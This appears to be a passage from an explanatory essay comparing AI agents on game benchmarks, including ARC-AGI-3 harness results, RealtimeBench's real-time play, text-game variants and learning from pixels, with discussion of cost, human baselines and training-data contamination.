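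In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built this method into a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts the result of each action, compares the predictions with everything that has happened so far, and corrects the code when they disagree. Once the predictions match, the model can test plans in the program without using moves in the real game.

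Zeng and colleagues report an unverified score of 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% in the foundation's own test. The comparison exaggerates the gain because they used the public games, which are easier. They also used the stronger model to replay every game that had scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores.

These methods may not carry over to every game. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers develop harnesses on three public games and then tried them on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but the model scored 0.0% in another game with or without it. So the model could read the grid well enough to solve the first game, but the harness's advice suited only some of the puzzles.

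There is also evidence that the grids themselves cause difficulty for models. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games with undisclosed rules, includes a side experiment with five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. People needed fewer moves than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. This suggests that their advantage in the originals came partly from being good at seeing spatial patterns. But the experiment covered only five games, and some of the original puzzles were too spatial to copy exactly.

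With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Once it understood a game, it rarely wasted actions. Before the release, the foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even once models could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

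### When the game keeps running

In ARC-AGI-3 the player can think for as long as it likes. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, in which the game keeps running while the model thinks, and the model's previous action continues until it chooses a new one. The benchmark has 180 tasks from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. It is the source of the earlier comparison in which GPT-6.1 Sol won with the game paused and lost with it running. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left when that was safe, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the snake turned, it was one row lower, and it ran into a deadly object.

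GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.12 out of 100 in Snake, equivalent to eating one piece of food in ten games. The faster model, Jev, averaged about 13 pieces per game. Jev rates the legal actions in about half a second instead of writing out an answer.

Answering quickly wasn't enough to score well either. Ten models of Jev's kind answered in under a second, but their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds.

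Pan and colleagues then used the slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to write short instructions for Jev to follow. GPT-6.1 Sol analysed Jev's failed games and tried other moves from saved positions with the clock stopped. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on the test tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game.

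The instructions also helped models that hadn't helped produce them. One small model's score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, though about four-fifths of that gain came from a single game about avoiding obstacles. This learning happens between games and requires saved positions and practice tasks, so it doesn't help an agent that has to work out a game while playing it for the first time.

RealtimeBench describes each game in text, so it doesn't measure the delays and mistakes that reading a screen would add. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with nearly the same name, uses 50 game and web tasks to test models that accept images. The best of 12 leading models succeeded in 44% of attempts in real time. The researchers also tried a clock that advances with the amount of text a model produces, so that a slow server wouldn't put a model at a disadvantage. Substantial gaps remained, and more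 reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### How this compares with learning from pixels

These results could mean that inference during play has overcome the limits of the earlier agents. CoinRun agents needed thousands of training levels to cope with new levels of the same game, whereas Astra worked out new rules and goals within a single playthrough. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. The evidence supports his claim for slow, fully visible puzzles with fixed rules.

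The results are harder to interpret for agents that learn from a screen. An ARC-AGI-3 grid has 4,096 cells, each with one of 16 colours, and the colours don't vary with distance or lighting as they do in Doom. A model that receives the grid as numbers has less to interpret than a Doom agent, though more than the StarCraft build-order network. The comparison also depends on how the model controls the game. Luo and colleagues distinguish a language model that calls ready-made game commands from a policy that works the keyboard and mouse, because the commands perform part of the task. For example, a model doesn't have to learn to steer if a command walks the character to a named object.

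Familiarity is another advantage in commercial games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has completed Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game from 2004. Strands Agents, in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, relays a report from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 did so from screenshots alone. This shows that such models can finish a long commercial game from images, at least when its battles are turn-based. But players have been writing guides to Pokémon for decades, and Sol scored only 7.78% in games that nobody had written about.

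The private ARC-AGI-3 games reduce this problem but don't remove it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an older ARC benchmark, the model matched numbers to the right colours even though the prompt didn't explain which number stood for which colour. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. A company could also generate thousands of games like the public ARC-AGI-3 ones and train on them, and a test score wouldn't reveal it. This is partly why the foundation made the private games different from the public ones.

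Broad training may supply much of what the Atari agents lacked when cars stopped or a boxer changed colour. But because of that training, Astra's score is little evidence of how well a network generalises when it has learned only from pixels and reward. The Doom test of Game-TARS came closer to a direct comparison, but the general-purpose models that Game-TARS outscored there date from 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 scores rose.
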